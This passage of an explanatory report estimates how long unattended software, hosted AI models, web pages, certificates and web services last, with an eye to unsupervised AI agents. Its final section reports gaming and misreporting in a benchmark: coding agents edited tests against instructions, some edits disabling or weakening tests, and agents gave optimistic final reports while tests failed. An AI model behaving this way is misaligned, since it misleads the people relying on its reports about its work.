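The newer models in the table had shorter lifetimes, and Kim cites trackers that put typical lifetimes at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. OpenAI's lists are weak evidence for such a trend, because a 2025 model that will last 30 months would not be on them yet, so the recent models on them are bound to be the short-lived ones. All 20 models had lifetimes of at least a year.

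OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised ones, but previews sometimes get as little as two weeks. It may give less notice if there are safety or compliance concerns. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the stated minimum, and listed no reason. Anthropic promises at least 60 days and, according to Kim, gave between 60 and 114 when it retired its Claude 3 models. Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date and may later move it, as it did with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it postponed from March to June 2026.

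Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that keeping old models publicly available is costly and complex. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until then, an agent that depended on a retired model can't use it.

The half-life formula doesn't suit these retirements, because the chance of retirement is close to zero for most of a model's life and then certain on a particular day. An agent that starts with a new model might have 19 months before it has to switch, while one that starts with a year-old model might have seven. OpenAI includes the retirement date in a list of models that software can query, so an agent could easily check it without anybody reading the warning emails.

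Developers often miss these deadlines. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and matched 3,933 to a shutdown that had already happened. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the replacements after the shutdown date. Of the late replacements that Kim's team confirmed by hand, 40% were repairs to a working product and 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82% figure is not the share of applications that broke. Applications that nobody repaired are mostly missing from the data.

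Longer notice seems to help developers switch before a shutdown. They made 89% of the replacements for Anthropic's models after the shutdown, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, whose shutdown was announced a year in advance. The Assistants API was also harder to replace, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

In about 8% of the confirmed replacements, the application had hidden the failure. One dog-breed identification program had returned "Golden Retriever" every time because its error handling supplied a default when the model didn't respond. An agent that checked only whether its tools returned an answer would miss a fault like this.

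The repair is usually small. Replacing a model typically changed two files and added 14 lines, though applications built on specially trained models needed hundreds of lines. Changing the model's name isn't always enough, because some new models reject settings that the old ones accepted. An agent could make and test such a change itself, as long as the old model was still available.

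## How long web pages and lightly tended web services survive

An agent may also rely on ordinary web pages, such as the documentation it reads before a repair or the addresses from which it downloads files. Researchers have tested millions of web pages to see how many still load. They have also followed thousands of small web services that scientists publish and then maintain lightly or not at all. These services are the closest large sample to software left running on a server.

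### Deleted pages and lost domains

Link rot is the failure of a web address to return the page it once did. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) measured it for the Pew Research Center in *When Online Content Disappears*. They randomly sampled about 91,000 pages from each year from 2013 to 2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. In October and early November 2023, they tried to open all the sampled pages, nearly one million in total.

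A quarter of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. Of the full sample, 16% had disappeared from websites that still worked, and the other 9% were gone because the whole domain (the site's name, such as example.org) had stopped working.

A missing page is easier to recover from, because its owner may have moved it and a search might find it. Even a whole website that seems dead may have moved. When the Library of Congress (2013) followed up non-working links to websites it had archived, 82% of the sites still existed. The share would be lower for dead links in general, because the analysis left out more than 1,000 links to sites that had disappeared.

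Pew's count of dead pages is conservative. Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if its domain could not be found or its server returned one of nine error codes. They counted most pages that timed out as live, and also "soft 404s", which are error messages that a server labels as successful replies. But a few of the nine codes, such as "Service Unavailable", can indicate temporary errors.

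### Why one failure rate does not fit

If 8% of pages failed every year, about 57% would be gone after ten years, rather than the 38% observed. The mismatch is larger still, because most of the samples came from March or April, so 8% of the 2023 pages had disappeared in only about six months. At that pace, about 81% would be gone after ten years.

| Year of snapshot | Approximate time until the test | Share gone | Half-life at a constant rate |
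|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 years | 8% | 4 years |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% | 6 years |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2018 | 5.5 years | 31% | 10 years |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 15 years |

Pages therefore seem to fail most when they are young. Short-lived pages such as job adverts may disappear first and leave the durable ones behind, so an individual page doesn't necessarily get safer with age. Temporary faults could also exaggerate the early losses, since they would affect every year's sample. Age isn't the only influence, since 32% of the pages from 2019 were gone, compared with 26% of the older pages from 2017.

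Whole domains show a similar mixture. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, examined which domains reappeared across 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025. A single survival rate gave conflicting answers depending on how they measured the overlap. A model with two groups fitted better. In this model, the share of one snapshot's domains that reappear n snapshots later is

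share = k + (1 − k) × c × aⁿ

where k is a permanent core, a is the share of the other domains that survive from one snapshot to the next, and c is the share of those that a snapshot happens to include. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the share levels off at k, which was about 0.4. Six years of data can't show that the core is really permanent, and a domain that Common Crawl stops visiting looks the same as a dead one.

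Some links counted as early losses never worked. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* describes two older studies of links in computer science papers, which found that 20% to 23% of the links failed at first and another 5% to 10% failed each year after that. In a sample of 300 invalid addresses from one of these studies, 32% contained errors or were made-up examples.

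### Home pages and deeper pages

*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 35.3% of 27.3 million web addresses still worked in 2023. The Internet Archive had first saved these addresses between 1996 and 2021. Among the dead ones, home pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and pages deeper in a site only 1.3 years. An AI agent will often save the addresses of deeper pages, such as documentation.

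Both medians are too short for web pages in general, because they leave out every page that was still alive. The omission also makes newer pages look shorter-lived than they are, as it does for the recent models on OpenAI's retirement lists. Dead home pages first saved from 2012 onwards had a median lifespan of only 2.6 years.

Garg and colleagues found that 65% of the addresses in their sample were dead, far above Pew's 25%. Their sample goes back further, but this explains only part of the gap, since at least half of their addresses first saved in 2013 were dead, compared with Pew's 38%. They also counted timeouts and refused requests as dead, and they took their sample from a different archive.

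### Pages that load but have changed

The content at a web address can change while the address keeps working, which researchers call content drift. *Is This a Good Title? (2010)* reports that the address of the Hypertext 2006 conference had come to show unrelated content by 2010, and that the conference's pages had moved. Pew's researchers left content drift out of their study, so they would have counted this address as working.

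Drift may be more common than link rot. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Jones and colleagues in which more than 75% of the web references in scholarly papers led to content that had changed since it was cited. It also cites Massicotte and Botter, who found that 23% of the references in a university's doctoral theses had rotted and about half had drifted. Some of these changes may have been too small to matter to a reader.

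Redirects cause a similar problem. Garg and colleagues found that sites often forward requests for a deleted page to their home page. Other addresses led to login pages or online pharmacies, and 489 led to an upload of the music video used in the rickrolling prank. A script that checks only for a successful reply would accept all of these. An agent that reads the page would notice most of them, but might miss a small change to the instructions it was following.

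### Copies of dead pages

Some dead pages survive in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that the Wayback Machine had copies of about half of the dead pages in Pew's general sample.

The Internet Archive had copies of about 38% of the dead pages from 2013, so nearly a quarter of all the 2013 pages had neither a live version nor a copy. It had copies of nearly all the dead pages from the last three years because it has imported recent data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample. The older pages are therefore a better guide to how often dead pages are archived.

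An agent could save its own copies of any documentation it needs while the pages still load.

### Web services that scientists publish

Biologists often publish small web services alongside their papers. A user typically submits data, such as a protein sequence, and a program on the university's server returns an analysis. For *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services* (2020), Kern, Fehlmann and Keller collected 2,396 of these services from papers published since 2010. They opened each service's main page daily from April to August 2020 and counted the service as unavailable if the page returned an error or contained a phrase such as "has been discontinued".

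More than 90% of the services from 2019 and 2020 were reachable, compared with about 50% of those from 2010, which gives a half-life of about ten years. Between those years, the share fell nearly in a straight line as services got older. If the same number of services fail every year, each remaining service's risk of failure rises, because fewer are left. Web pages show the opposite pattern. If the line continued, about 10% of services would be reachable after 20 years, whereas a constant ten-year half-life would leave 25%. However, as with the old Android apps, the older services may have been less reliable from the start.

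A single test can be misleading, because 48.4% of the services were reachable on some days but not others. Another 31% were always reachable and 20.6% never were. The median outage lasted one day.

Some of the dead services needed very little attention to come back online. Kern and colleagues emailed the developers of 47 recent services that had been unreachable for two weeks, and about half came back, 14 of them within a day. An agent that regularly tested its own services from another computer might catch faults like these without waiting for someone to report them.

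Later counts are broadly similar. *Aviator* (Fehlmann, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor, built by the same group, that checks 9,417 scientific websites twice a day. It lists a site as offline only after 14 days without a successful visit, so short outages don't count. In April 2021, 17 of 67 tools for one kind of genetics research (25%) were offline, close to the 26% of services that Kern and colleagues couldn't reach on their first day.

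*The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue* (Rigden and Fernández, 2025) gives the most recent count. Over a year, 899 entries in a directory of molecular biology databases were reviewed and 319 discontinued addresses were removed. This is not a yearly failure rate, because the databases may have stopped working long before they were reviewed.

### Live pages with broken tools

Kern and colleagues tested only the main page, so their figures are an upper limit on how many services worked. In *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology* (2011), Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues examined 927 services that the journal Nucleic Acids Research had featured between 2003 and 2009. They also tried to use the services.

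Only 9% of the services had disappeared completely, and 72% were still at their published address, but the researchers could confirm only 45% as working. Another 13% had a page that loaded but a tool that didn't work. The researchers could not fairly test the remaining 33%, usually because those services supplied no example data.

Of the live services that the researchers could test, 22% were broken. If the same share of the 2010 services that Kern and colleagues could reach were broken, only 39% of that year's services still worked, and the half-life falls from ten years to about seven. Even seven years could be too long an estimate, because the journal's services are among the best in the field. Seelow (2026), in *The 24th annual Nucleic Acids Research Web Server Issue (2026)*, explains that the journal's editors have put much of their effort into checking that services are technically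 sound before publication.

*Beyond blast* summarises a 2015 study by Attwood and colleagues that gives a longer estimate. They counted a biological database as dead if its server didn't respond or a major function, such as search, had failed. More than 60% were dead after 18 years, which implies a half-life of just under 14 years.

Interfaces meant for programs can fail more often than the pages people see. In June 2025, Macgregor and Davidson tested 3,751 European repositories, which are websites where universities and other organisations store research papers and data. They found 22% of the websites dead, compared with 44% of the interfaces that other programs use to collect records. In 148 cases, the home page redirected visitors to another address but the machine interface was dead, so a person might not have noticed a failure that would have broken any program using the old interface.

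Macgregor and Davidson calculate that about 1.1% of the websites and 2.4% of the machine interfaces fail each year. These rates are too low because the calculation treats every repository as if it had been running for 23 years. Many opened later, and new launches worldwide peaked in 2012. If the average repository was 13 years old, the half-life would be about 36 years for the websites and 16 for the machine interfaces.

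### Neglected services among maintained ones

None of these studies reports separate lifetimes for neglected and maintained services, so the half-lives they report probably overestimate how long an untended system would last. Developers' replies to a survey by Schultheiss and colleagues indicated that 24% of services had no plan for maintenance after the original developers left. Many of the others presumably had somebody to restart the server or renew the domain name.

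The survival rate of a group that includes maintained services can overstate how long neglected ones last. Suppose that 50 of 100 services still work after ten years, and that people maintained 40 of the 100 throughout. If 36 of those 40 survived, only 14 of the 60 neglected ones did. The half-life is then ten years for the whole group but less than five for the neglected services.

Surviving services also tend to be more popular. *Availability of web servers significantly boosts citations rates of bioinformatics methods* reports a median citation rate of 17.9 for prediction tools with working servers, compared with 5.2 for those no longer available. Developers may maintain a service because it is popular, but a working service also attracts more citations.

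Some web services close for reasons other than decay. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* found that 26 of 79 databases in one field had disappeared. It suggests that some closed because they had lost their funding or their webmaster, and others because they had become redundant. An unsupervised agent would have no webmaster to lose, and nobody would shut it down because a better tool had appeared, but it would still need money for its server.

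Neglected services don't always fail quickly. *Towards a catalogue of biodiversity databases* found 266 relevant databases that were still accessible, of which 139 were being updated as of 2017 and 127 were not. It is unclear how long those 127 had gone without attention, and somebody may have kept maintaining the servers without adding any data.

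## What stops software that is never changed, and what has run for years

Freezing a program and its dependencies avoids package updates and failed rebuilds, but the program can still fail when certificates expire, counters overflow, memory or disks fill up, or attackers exploit unpatched flaws. Some programs have still run for many years without anyone looking after them.

### How a certificate chain expires

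A certificate is a signed file that ties a name, such as a web address, to a cryptographic key. When a program opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the standard protocol, the server sends its certificate and the program checks who signed it. Usually an intermediate authority signs the server's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate authority's certificate. The program already has a list of root certificates it trusts. Each certificate has an expiry date, and the check normally fails once any certificate linking the server to the root has expired. Renewing the server's own certificate doesn't help if the intermediate one has expired.

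This seems to be what happened to Google's Chromecast, a small device that plays video or sound sent from a phone. The second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio went on sale in 2015. According to the programmer's blog mensfeld.pl, a phone checks the device's certificate to confirm that it is genuine before connecting. An intermediate certificate that this check relies on was valid for ten years and expired on 9 March 2025, according to Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos*. Phones began to reject the devices as "untrusted", although nothing on the devices had changed.

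Some owners made things worse by trying a factory reset, a standard remedy, because a reset Chromecast has to be set up again and set-up was failing too. On its support forum, Google (2025) told owners on 10 March not to reset their devices. It had identified the cause by 11 March, began sending out new firmware (the device's built-in software) on 13 March, and declared the problem fixed on 17 March. Reset devices also needed a new version of Google's phone app, which reached everyone on 20 March.

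Google never publicly stated the cause, according to Gadget Hacks, so the certificate explanation comes from outsiders, though it fits the timing very well. Whatever the exact fault, the owners could not have kept their devices working for long without Google, whose engineers had to write new firmware for a ten-year-old product. An AI agent that responded to the error by wiping the device and reinstalling its software would have been worse off than one that did nothing.

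### Shorter certificates for public websites

Certificates for public websites expire much sooner than ten years, and their maximum lifetime is falling. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules. In April 2025 its members voted 29 to 0, with five abstentions, to cut the maximum in stages. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives the start and end of the schedule, and the certificate issuer DigiCert lists the steps between.

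| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Renewals needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

The 200-day limit is already in force, according to the guide *47 day certificates* (November 2026). Some customers will face shorter limits earlier. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) tells staff to expect a 90-day limit from 31 December 2026 because of how their supplier is applying Google Chrome's policies.

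The main reason for the cuts is that the facts recorded in a certificate can go out of date after it is issued. For example, a domain may change hands while the old owner still has a valid certificate for it. Issuers can revoke a certificate, but programs don't reliably check for revocation, though they do enforce expiry dates. The Forum also expects shorter lifetimes to push website owners towards automatic renewal.

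If somebody renews a website's certificate by hand and never does so again, visitors will start seeing security warnings within 200 days, or within 47 days if the certificate was issued after March 2029. Automatic renewal removes this deadline, but the renewals have to keep succeeding. If each renewal had a 1% chance of failing permanently, to take an illustrative figure, the half-life would be about 75 years with 398-day certificates and about nine years with 47-day certificates. Renewal software normally tries again after a failure, so 1% may be too pessimistic for a well-run set-up, but the risk still grows with the number of renewals.

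The renewal software also relies on the certificate issuer's web API, so it can't be left unchanged forever. Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, switched off the first version of its API in June 2021, and websites whose renewal software supported only that version could no longer renew their certificates. From 2029, issuers will also be able to reuse proof of control over a domain for only ten days, down from 398, so nearly every renewal will need new proof.

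The Forum's rules apply only to certificates for servers that the public reaches over the internet. The owner of a private system can act as its own authority and issue certificates for internal use that last for decades. The danger then is that the expiry date is so far away that nobody remembers it, as happened with the Chromecast.

Programs that only connect to other people's servers have a different problem, because their list of trusted root certificates gets old. On 30 September 2021, a root certificate that many Let's Encrypt websites had relied on expired. The websites had valid certificates under a newer root, but some old phones and programs didn't have that root on their lists, or handled the expired one badly, and could no longer connect. Any agent that calls a hosted language model or web API depends on such a list. Root certificates usually last for years, so a list that is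 never updated usually does too, but eventually the agent will be unable to connect.

### An expiry that stopped almost nothing

The largest recent test of certificate expiry had a much milder result. Secure Boot, a feature of modern PCs, checks the signature on start-up software before running it. Since its introduction, PCs have carried the same Microsoft certificates for this check, issued in 2011. According to Microsoft (2025), they were due to expire on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

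PCs kept starting after Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired. After the June expiry dates, Lukoshko (2026), lead architect of the Linux distribution AlmaLinux, wrote in *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired* that existing systems "continue to boot exactly as before". After the last certificate expired in October, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that Windows PCs that had not received the replacement certificates also still started.

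A PC that is never updated can still start after its Secure Boot certificates expire, because the firmware doesn't check the expiry dates. Zaidi explains in *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June* that a computer has no reliable way to confirm the time while it is starting up. Microsoft can no longer sign new start-up software with the old certificates, but the firmware still accepts everything Microsoft has already signed with them.

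According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without the new certificates still installs ordinary Windows updates, but not fixes for the software that runs first when the PC starts. Linux users have a grace period because, on many systems, the current version of the small program that starts Linux under Secure Boot has both old and new signatures. The next version may have only the new signature, and older computers may not trust that version, according to the Debian Wiki.

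Some of those computers will never get the new certificates. Dell doesn't plan to supply the necessary firmware for PCs whose support ended before 2026, and HP and Lenovo have similar cut-offs, according to Digital Citizen's *windows secure boot certificate updates are still rolling out*. Microsoft blocked the update on certain PCs in July 2026 after the certificate replacement went wrong on them, according to Collins (2026), *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*.

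So an untouched computer is in less danger than one that somebody updates carelessly. If an agent installed a new boot program on a PC that lacks the new certificate, the PC could fail to start, and an agent running on that PC could not undo the change.

Windows Update has a harsher deadline in 2027. PCs use certificates to confirm that they are connected to Microsoft's real update servers, and some of these certificates expire on 17 May and 19 June. The replacements arrive through the monthly updates. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that PCs without them will no longer receive any updates. Most supported versions of Windows need the July 2026 update or a later one.

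Here the date does matter, because the PC checks it. The PC will keep running its programs, so a frozen system is again mostly unaffected. But somebody who pauses updates for a year and then tries to resume them may find that the usual way no longer works. Supported PCs can recover if someone downloads the missing update from Microsoft's catalogue and installs it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*). An agent could do that too, if it worked out what had gone wrong. PCs with unsupported versions of Windows have to move to a newer version, which older hardware may not be able to run.

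### Clocks and counters that run out

Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a signed 32-bit number. The largest value such a number can hold is

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647

which corresponds to 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later the number wraps round to its most negative value, and the program treats the date as 13 December 1901. Timers may then never go off, and files appear to come from the future. Certificate checks would fail as well, because every certificate has a start date later than 1901.

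Newer systems mostly store the time in 64 bits, which is enough for billions of years. The Linux kernel has let 32-bit systems use 64-bit times since version 5.6, released in 2020, but programs compiled earlier keep the old format until someone rebuilds them, which doesn't happen in a frozen stack. The machines most at risk are small 32-bit devices such as routers and industrial controllers. A 64-bit server is probably safe unless it has an old program, database or disk format that still stores dates in 32 bits.

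Some programs reach the 2038 limit early because they calculate future dates. AOLserver, a web server program, used a timeout of one billion seconds to mean that a database request should never expire. From 13 May 2006, a time one billion seconds ahead fell after the limit. The calculated deadlines came out as dates in the past, and the servers started failing even though their software and settings had not changed.

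Hardware can contain the same kind of fault. In November 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation (about three years and nine months) and that their data could not be recovered. The number is 2¹⁵, one more than a signed 16-bit counter can hold. Keeping copies on several drives usually protects data when one drive breaks, but drives installed on the same day would have failed at nearly the same time. A firmware update prevented the failure, so the affected drives would fail only if nobody updated them.

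A constant hazard rate describes these failures poorly, as it does the retirement of hosted models. An owner who knows the dates can plan around them, but nobody has a complete list of the dates in a large stack, and most go unnoticed until they arrive. Setting a test copy's clock forward by ten or fifteen years would reveal many of them in an afternoon, though it would miss counters of running time like the one in the drives.

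### Faults that build up in a running process

Software aging, by contrast, depends on how long a program has run since its last restart. If a program leaks two megabytes of memory an hour and the computer has four gigabytes to spare, the memory runs out after 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, so a one-day test would show nothing wrong.

Small arithmetic errors can also accumulate. The best-documented case is the failure of the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the Gulf War. *Patriot Missile Defense* (US General Accounting Office, 1992) traced it to a very slight error in how the system converted its clock reading into seconds. The error grew the longer the system ran.

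| Hours since restart | Error in where the system looked for a missile |
|---|---|
| 8 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 137 metres |
| 100 | 687 metres |

Restarting the system would have set the error back to zero, but after about 20 hours of running, the error was large enough for the system to miss its target. The battery had been running for about 100 hours on 25 February 1991 when it failed to track an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Army officials had warned users about "very long run times" a few days earlier, but had not said how long was too long.

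A fault in the Boeing 787 took much longer to trigger. A counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, which is how long it takes to count to 2³¹ in hundredths of a second. All the units could then shut down together. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch the aircraft's power off and on periodically to prevent this. Laboratory testing had revealed the fault, and few aircraft would ever have stayed powered for 248 days.

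These examples range from less than a day to eight months, and they are not a random sample, because people report faults with dramatic results but not slow leaks that end in a routine restart. They suggest that a program can pass every ordinary test and still fail after running for weeks or months. Such faults don't seem especially common. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An Empirical Investigation of Fault Types in Space Mission System Software*, classified 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions and found that 4.4% were of the kind that build up over time. Spacecraft software gets far more testing than most, so other software could well have a larger share.

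Nightly restarts prevent most such failures, but they don't stop a disk from filling up. A program that writes 100 megabytes of logs a day will fill 50 gigabytes of free space in 500 days, and many programs stop working when they can't write to the disk. Deleting old logs automatically prevents this, and most server systems are set up to do it for their own logs. The risk comes from files nobody thought of, such as temporary downloads or failed uploads. An AI agent that keeps notes, transcripts and copies of its own work would fill a disk faster than most programs and need a rule for deleting them.

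Regular restarts have a cost too, since a program whose password or certificate has expired may carry on until somebody restarts it.

In 2013, Ars Technica reported on a file server that had run continuously for more than 16 years on NetWare 3.12, an operating system from the 1990s. Its owners had just switched it off because its disk drives had become noisy, though the software still worked. One server doesn't establish the average, and thousands like it must have crashed or been scrapped in the meantime, but it shows that a running process doesn't have to wear out within a few years.

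### Attacks on systems that nobody patches

The usual objection to leaving software alone is security. Developers regularly find flaws in published software, and once a flaw is public, attackers can look for computers that still have it. For flaws that attackers are known to have used, the security company Mandiant put the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023.

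VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, found that 32.1% of the flaws added to its list in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were published. In a January 2026 report, it counted 884 newly exploited flaws for all of 2025 and put the share at about 29%. Even an owner who installed every patch on the day of release could have been attacked through these flaws first.

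These percentages are shares of the flaws that attackers used. Researchers and companies published more than 40,000 flaws in 2025, so the 884 equal roughly 2% of a year's total, and some of the 884 were older flaws that attackers had only just started using. To estimate a hazard rate, we would need the chance that a particular neglected computer will be attacked, which neither company's figures give.

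How soon attackers exploit a flaw also matters less for a frozen system than for a maintained one. A maintained system is in danger from the time a flaw is published until the owner installs the patch, but a frozen system never gets the patch, so it makes little difference whether the first attack comes after five days or 63. Every flaw found in the frozen system's software stays open, and the number of open flaws only goes up.

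Whether attackers can reach the flaw matters more. A computer that accepts connections from the whole internet is exposed to anyone who scans for it. One that accepts no incoming connections and talks only to a few known services is at much less risk, even with years-old software. The risk for an agent that reads web pages and email is in between, because hostile content can reach it without anybody connecting to its computer.

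A successful attack doesn't always stop the software. Ransomware, which scrambles the owner's files so that the attacker can demand payment, usually does. But many attackers want to use the computer quietly for their own purposes, so they have good reason to keep it running. A compromised server may therefore run for as long as a clean one, though it has already failed if "works" means following only its owner's instructions.

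### Old programs on stable interfaces

Compiled programs, which have already been translated into machine code, can last for decades if the operating system's binary interface stays compatible. This interface is the set of rules by which a compiled program uses the operating system's services. If the rules stay the same, the program needs no source code, compiler or registry to keep working on a newer version of the system.

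IBM mainframes have the longest record of running old software. IBM designed them so that programs written for the System/360, announced in 1964, could run on later models, and many customers still run code from that period. Current versions of Windows can also run many 32-bit programs from the 1990s without changes. They can't run older 16-bit programs, because Microsoft left out support for those from 64-bit Windows.

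The Linux kernel's rule against breaking users' programs gives similar protection, but only to programs that need nothing except the kernel. Developers can meet that condition by copying every library a program uses into the program itself, which is called static linking. Most Linux programs instead load shared libraries from the system when they start, and the developers of those libraries make no such promise. An old program could fail on a new Linux system because a library was missing, then run normally once somebody supplied it.

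Despite the kernel's rule, its developers removed support in 2022 for a.out, the file format that Linux programs used until the mid-1990s. By then almost nobody had such programs, which fits Torvalds's view that a breakage counts only if a user notices it. Apple drops support for old programs much sooner. In October 2019, macOS Catalina dropped support for all 32-bit programs, so those programs stopped opening once a user upgraded. Macs that stayed on the previous version could still run them.

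All of these are promises about upgrades, which a frozen system doesn't need until its hardware fails. The owner then has to find a computer that can run the old operating system or an operating system that can run the old program. A virtual machine often solves both problems, and people still run programs from the 1980s this way. So a frozen stack can outlast its computer if a complete copy exists somewhere else and somebody, or some agent, starts it there.

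### Malware that outlived its operators

Abandoned malware makes up the largest known groups of software that have run with no maintainer at all. Most owners of the infected computers don't know it is there. Security researchers can count these programs because the programs keep trying to contact their former operators at addresses the researchers now control.

Conficker is a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, which appeared in late 2008. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed six years of contact records in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. The operators had long since abandoned the worm, but nearly a million computers still had it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, had counted about seven million infected addresses in October 2009. A fall from seven million to one million in about five and a half years gives

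h = −ln(1/7) / 5.5 = 0.35 a year

and a half-life of about two years.

This half-life is a rough figure, because the two counts used different methods and an internet address is not the same as a computer. It also describes the group of copies, not a single copy. Conficker could still infect new computers, which would have made up for some of the losses, so a typical copy may have lasted for less time than the half-life.

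On the other hand, few of the copies can have stopped because of software decay. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker disappeared more slowly than computers running Windows XP, the operating system where it was most common. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. Most copies probably disappeared when an owner replaced a computer or reinstalled its operating system, and the worm's code seems to have kept working as long as the computer did.

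PlugX is a second case. In *Unplugging PlugX* (2024), the security company Sekoia described taking over an internet address that the operators of one self-spreading version had abandoned. From September 2023, between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses contacted it each day, and nearly 2.5 million over six months. The daily figure is the better guide to the number of live copies, because home connections often change address, so the six-month total can count the same computer many times. The daily figure is still uncertain, because an office with hundreds of computers may share one address. Sekoia's counts cover too short a period to calculate a reliable rate of decline, and governments soon began removing the program. In January 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that it had deleted PlugX from about 4,200 American computers.

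Both counts include any copy that still starts and sends a message, which is a very weak test of whether software works. The copies were meant to carry out their operators' instructions, which they could no longer do once the operators were gone. A web service whose page loads but whose tool is broken would also pass this test.

Both programs could last because they needed very little. They came as compiled machine code, used parts of Windows that Microsoft kept stable, and had no packages to reinstall or bills to pay. The NetWare server and the old mainframe programs share most of these traits. The malware also had free hosting, because the owners of the infected computers paid for the electricity, replaced broken parts and restarted the machines after power cuts for their own reasons. A copy was still lost when the owner threw the computer away, however stable the software was.

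## How well AI agents repair software that has decayed

An AI agent needs far more to keep running than Conficker or PlugX did, so how long it lasts depends partly on how well it can repair its own software. In tests published in 2026, coding agents (language models that can read files, edit code and run commands) typically fixed about half of the broken programs they were given. They fixed nearly nine in ten when the cause was a famous, well-documented update. The researchers told the agents that something was broken, but an unsupervised agent would have to discover that itself.

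### Old code on new versions of Python and Java

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoRescue*, tested agents on 193 Python and 122 Java projects that had stopped working because of environment decay. They confirmed that each project's tests passed in a recreation of its original environment and failed on Python 3.13 or Java 21 with current packages. All the Java projects and 47 of the Python ones had gone at least a year without changes. The other 146 Python projects were old snapshots of active projects, taken just before a maintainer fixed a compatibility problem.

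Each agent received the failing project with no description of the fault. It could edit the project's code but was told not to edit the tests, change the list of dependencies or install packages. A repair succeeded if none of the old tests failed and nearly as many passed as before.

GPT-5.2, running in OpenAI's Codex software, repaired 51.8% of the Python projects, the most of any model. Four other models, all running in Anthropic's Claude Code, repaired between 36.8% and 51.3%. The systems succeeded on partly different projects, so 62.7% were repaired by at least one of the five. Pyupgrade, a conventional program that modernises Python code by fixed rules, repaired 14.5%.

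Scores on Java projects were higher. The model Kimi K2.5 repaired 83.6% of them, and 88.5% were repaired by at least one of three systems. However, the researchers had already updated the projects' build settings and excluded any that this alone fixed.

Agents struggled most when a repair needed matching changes across a whole project. In the Python library flexx, for example, three connected parts had to change together, and the Claude Code systems often made individually correct changes that didn't work together. GPT-5.2 fixed all 14 Python projects of this kind, and no other system fixed more than two. This comparison probably makes GPT-5.2 look better than it is, because the researchers judged difficulty from successful repairs, so the 14 exclude projects that no system repaired.

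Sixty-seven of the Python projects were not repaired by any system, but 25 of these came close, with at least 95% of their tests passing. Agents often stopped too early. In an estimated 32% to 76% of failed sessions, depending on the system, the agent's final message was optimistic although tests were visibly failing. An unsupervised agent that did this would go back to work with its software still broken. In about 30% of failed sessions, the agent had at some point passed all the tests or done much better than it did at the end, so saving and restoring the best version might have helped.

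### Edits to the tests

The agents often broke the rule against editing tests. When Lin and colleagues removed those edits and reran the Python tests, the Claude Code systems' scores fell to between 19.7% and 24.4%. GPT-5.2 had rarely edited tests, and its score fell only to 49.7%.

About 90% of the agents' edits to tests were plausible updates, such as moving tests from an outdated testing tool to its replacement. The other 10% disabled a test or weakened what it checked. Human maintainers also edited tests, in about 10% of comparable fixes.

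Removing test edits afterwards understates the agents' ability, because an agent that can't edit tests may find another repair. Kimi K2.5 scored 22.8% when the researchers removed its test edits, but 41.5% when software blocked such edits from the start. GLM-5 gained much less from blocking, scoring 29.5% instead of 24.4%. The project cerberus, for example, used pkg_resources, the module whose removal broke the OpenStack package. With test edits blocked, Kimi wrote a small replacement for the module, and the old tests ran as before.

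Nobody would be checking an unsupervised agent's edits. Its tests would be more trustworthy if the agent had no permission to change them.

### Repaired packages in real use

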